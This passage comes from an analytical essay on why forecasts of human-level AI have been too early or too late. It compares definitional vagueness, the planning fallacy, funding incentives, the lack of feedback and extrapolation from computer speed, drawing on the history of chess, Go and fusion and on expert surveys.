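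Changing the definition can move a forecast date by more than half a century. This strongly supports the claim that the missing definition makes forecasts unreliable, but not the stronger claim that it makes them too early, because nobody can yet say which of the dates is wrong. The choice of definition doesn't excuse the founders' forecasts either. In 1980 machines could not do every task or every occupation, so Simon's forecast was wrong whichever he meant.

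### Chess, Go and fusion power

In 1957, Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The target was exact, but Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, 40 years after the forecast.

In this case researchers had an outline of the method. In 1950 Shannon had described a chess program that would follow every line of play for a few moves, score the positions it reached and choose the best. He calculated that three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. A machine that checked one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes to check them all, while Deep Blue, at 200 million a second, could check that many in five seconds. Simon and his colleagues hoped to examine far fewer positions by choosing moves more as people do. Simon knew what he was aiming for but was wrong about which method would achieve it first.

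Later forecasts about chess were better. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and another AI researcher that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. In 1990 Kurzweil, extending the rise in chess programs' playing strength, predicted that one would beat the best human players by about 2000. The goal was no more exact than it had been in 1957, but programs now played well enough to be rated on the same scale as people, so forecasters could measure how far the programs had to go and how fast they were improving. Defining the goal doesn't by itself provide such measurements, and nobody has anything like chess ratings for general intelligence.

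Forecasts about precisely defined goals can also be far too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it happened 19 years later. Researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected to wait 22 years for an AI that could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and only 17 for one that could install the electrical wiring in a new house. If OpenAI's claims to have solved long-standing open problems hold up, the forecast for proving theorems was about 20 years too late.

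Experts' forecasts differ even when the goal is exact. The Millennium Prize problems in mathematics have published rules for what counts as a solution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

Fusion power is the best-known case outside computing. A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei, as stars do, and it is useful only if it releases more energy than people put in. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In the American government's 1976 plan, the date for a demonstration reactor depended on funding, from 1990 with the most money to never with the least. Congress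 didn't pay for the faster versions, so the early dates failed at least partly for lack of money.

Even when physicists can measure a goal precisely, whether they have met it can depend on which energy they count as input. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, was supposed to get more energy out of its fuel than the laser delivered by 2012. It did so in December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. That ratio of about 1.5 counts as success. But the laser had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and the ratio of fuel output to grid energy was about 0.01.

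Physicists understood the reactions in stars well by 1955, and some of them promised controlled fusion within a set time. They did not know how unstable hot gas would be when they tried to confine it. Yudkowsky's remark that astronomers never promised to make a star, because they understood how hard it was, looks less convincing given this history.

Forecasts for chess and fusion were decades too early even though the goals were exact, so a missing definition isn't necessary for that kind of failure. It could still make AI forecasts worse. Chess and fusion were also chosen as examples because their forecasts famously failed. The United States set an equally exact goal in 1961, to land people on the moon by the end of the decade, and achieved it in 1969 after spending a great deal of money.

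### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In the best-known experiments, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students' predictions averaged 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted.

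Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. People mostly imagined the steps ahead and seldom recalled how long similar tasks had taken. They also blamed past delays on one-off causes, such as a broken computer. When the researchers made people connect their past experience with the present task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic. Observers who predicted somebody else's finishing time overestimated it.

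This explains why forecasts would be too early, which the missing definition cannot explain without an extra premise. It also explains how clever people could repeat the mistake after seeing others make it. But there are two difficulties, the first being that Simon's chess forecast was much further off than the students' predictions. The students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, while a computer took four times as long as Simon had forecast to become chess champion. At the students' rate, it would have become champion in about 1973. Overruns may well be larger on projects lasting decades than on a thesis, but the experiments don't show that.

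The other difficulty is that journalists and other outsiders gave nearly the same spread of dates as the experts in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. If the planning fallacy were the main cause, AI researchers should give earlier dates than outsiders, who aren't doing the work. However, the outsiders may simply have been repeating what researchers told them, in which case the planning fallacy could still be the underlying cause.

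### Funding and publicity

Forecasters may also exaggerate to win funding. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune magazine in a 1982 interview, which Muehlhauser quotes, that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is unusually direct evidence, since Winston was describing his own field and had nothing obvious to gain by saying so.

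But researchers can exaggerate to a sponsor without believing the exaggeration. If incentives were the main cause, people should predict much earlier dates in published forecasts than in surveys, where they have little to gain. AI Impacts compared the two and found a difference of less than a decade. Turing also had no grant that depended on his fifty-year forecast.

Publicity can also push forecasts in either direction. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the hype cycle, a model that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It adds two curves. One is excitement, which rises as people catch enthusiasm from one another and falls when the technology disappoints them. The other is the technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The sum rises to a peak, drops into a trough and climbs again. If forecasts follow the excitement, they should be too early near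 the peak and too late in the trough. That roughly matches the history of neural networks, but the model has no fixed length for each stage, so it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance.

Today the people with the most to gain do expect the fastest progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared the company's staff with American adults. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Portfolio reports a similar pattern in a panel survey, where the public expected less progress than experts on 71 per cent of the forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI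 companies.

This may reflect enthusiasm rather than money, since enthusiasm may have led the staff to the company, as it may have led others into AGI research. The staff may also know more about what AI can do. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of those at Anthropic said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. Somebody who sees such savings every day would reasonably expect more from AI, although programmers may be a poor guide to everyone else's work. We can't tell from the slope alone who is biased. In the past few years, surveyed experts have more often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while company heads have more often promised too much for the following year.

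### Forecasts without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala regard the lack of feedback as one of the main reasons to expect poor AI forecasts. A weather forecaster who predicts the next day's rain finds out about 365 times a year whether the forecast was right, while a researcher who makes one twenty-year AI prediction after another finds out only twice in a forty-year career.

Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when a problem recurs, they soon find out whether they were right, they can break the problem into parts, and they have tools to help them decide. They do badly when the problem is unique and changing and they have only their impressions to go on. The only favourable condition that forecasting human-level AI clearly meets is that everyone expects errors.

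Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is work that people know how to do and that mostly takes time and money. They think people predict it fairly well. For example, release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has been open since the nineteenth century, and mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove it.

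AI researchers are more willing to predict when a discovery will be made. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, but 66 per cent said that it already exists or will within five years. At least 19 of the 103 respondents gave both answers. Some of them may think that the discovery has already been made, but the rest were predicting that it would come within five years.

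Lack of feedback would explain why experts' dates looked so much like everybody else's. It is also consistent with what happened when feedback did arrive. Muehlhauser found that by the early to mid-1970s, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and were guarding against optimistic predictions. But a lack of feedback only lets people's initial errors persist, and doesn't push forecasts in any particular direction.

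### Extrapolation from computer speed

Some forecasters did measure progress, using the speed of computers. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of forecast "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The forecaster estimates the brain's computing power, extends the trend until computers match it, and expects AI at about that date.

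The method is appealing partly because large mistakes about the brain cause fairly small mistakes about the date. If matching the brain takes *k* times as much computing power as the forecaster thought, and computers double in power every *T* years, the date is wrong by *T* × log₂ *k* years. With *T* at two years, being wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about 20 years, since 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. The forecast is too early if the forecaster underestimated the brain, and too late if they overestimated it.

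The method's weakness is that it assumes AI needs only sustained work. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if the forecaster also shows that no new insight is needed, and they note that forecasters often skip this step. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 would probably agree. They estimated that AI would have progressed more slowly over the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen only half as fast, but they thought that less data, funding or research effort, or slower improvement in algorithms, would also have slowed it substantially.

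Extrapolation is a weak explanation for the failures. The Dartmouth proposal described a lack of good programs as a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. The forecasters who relied on computing power mostly came later, and some of their dates have held up better than anyone else's. For example, Moravec expected machines with a brain's power in the 2020s, and Legg expected human-level AI in the middle of that decade.

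### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be compared by asking what the record would look like if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | Direction of errors | Experts and lay people | Dispute over whether the goal has been reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say what counts as intelligence | Both ways | Equally bad | Yes |
| Nobody can say how intelligence works | Both ways, or early if the hidden work feels like none | Experts slightly better | Not for this reason |
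| Planning fallacy | Early | The people doing the work are earlier | No |
| Funding and publicity | Early in public, with late errors after a crash | People with something to sell are earlier | Perhaps, if sellers announce success too soon |
| No feedback | Both ways | Equally bad | No |
| Extrapolation from computer speed | Both ways | Depends on who uses it | No |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. The founders' forecasts were too early, but the 2016 survey erred in both directions and the 2022 survey's forecasts were too late, so an explanation that accounts only for forecasts that were too early can't cover the whole period. In the older collection of forecasts, experts and lay people gave similar dates, which favours the missing definition and the lack of feedback over the planning fallacy. Lay people now expect slower progress than experts do, which favours the planning fallacy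 or incentives, unless the experts are right.

The last column separates the explanations best. Nobody argued for long about whether Deep Blue had won, but people now argue about whether AGI exists. That argument is hard to explain without the missing definition, and so is the gap between tasks and occupations. The missing definition is therefore a plausible explanation for why forecasts of human-level AI vary so much and why people can't settle them. It doesn't explain well why the founders' forecasts were too early, because their chess forecasts from the same years were too early as well.

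Those early dates most likely arose because researchers overestimated how much of the work their first successes represented, planned as if nothing would go wrong, and had no earlier forecasts to learn from. Winston's remark suggests that money made the problem worse. The surviving evidence can't separate these causes, but a survey could do so for today's researchers. It would ask them to predict when their own laboratory and a rival with the same resources would each reach a milestone, sometimes anonymously and sometimes for publication. If the planning fallacy is at work, they should give their own laboratory the earlier date even when answering anonymously. If incentives are the cause, the early dates should mostly disappear from the anonymous answers.

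### Do past failures count against a new forecast?

Many people discount any forecast of human-level AI because so many have failed. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, writing about software agents, point out that inflated expectations in the past don't prove anything about the future. The failures are still evidence against new forecasts, though.

Suppose a forecasting method is equally likely to be fairly good, and right half the time, or poor, and right a tenth of the time. A new forecast then has a 30 per cent chance of being right. After five independent failures, the method has a 5 per cent chance of being fairly good, and the next forecast has a 12 per cent chance of being right. But if the five forecasters took their dates from one another, their failures count as only one, and the next forecast still has a 24 per cent chance.

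So it matters how many separate failures there have been. A few people who knew one another made most of the famous early forecasts, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. This record is closer to one large failure than to the long series people usually imagine.

How far to discount a new forecast also depends on whether it comes from the old method. If an executive announces that AI will overtake everyone next year and gives no more reason than Simon did, the forecast should be fully discounted. Forecasts that extend a measured trend have a different record, and should be judged by whether the trend measures the right thing. Discounting a forecast only takes away a reason to believe it, so if someone with a terrible record predicts human-level AI in ten years, that is no reason to believe it will take a hundred.

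People who discount these forecasts usually add years to them. This can make the forecasts worse, as it did when Levermore lengthened every predicted wait in the 2016 survey by half. By the 2022 survey, the recent record would have justified earlier dates for writing and coding.

Chess forecasts had a bad record too. Simon's deadline passed in 1967, and Deep Blue still lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, though anyone going only by that record would have bet on Kasparov.
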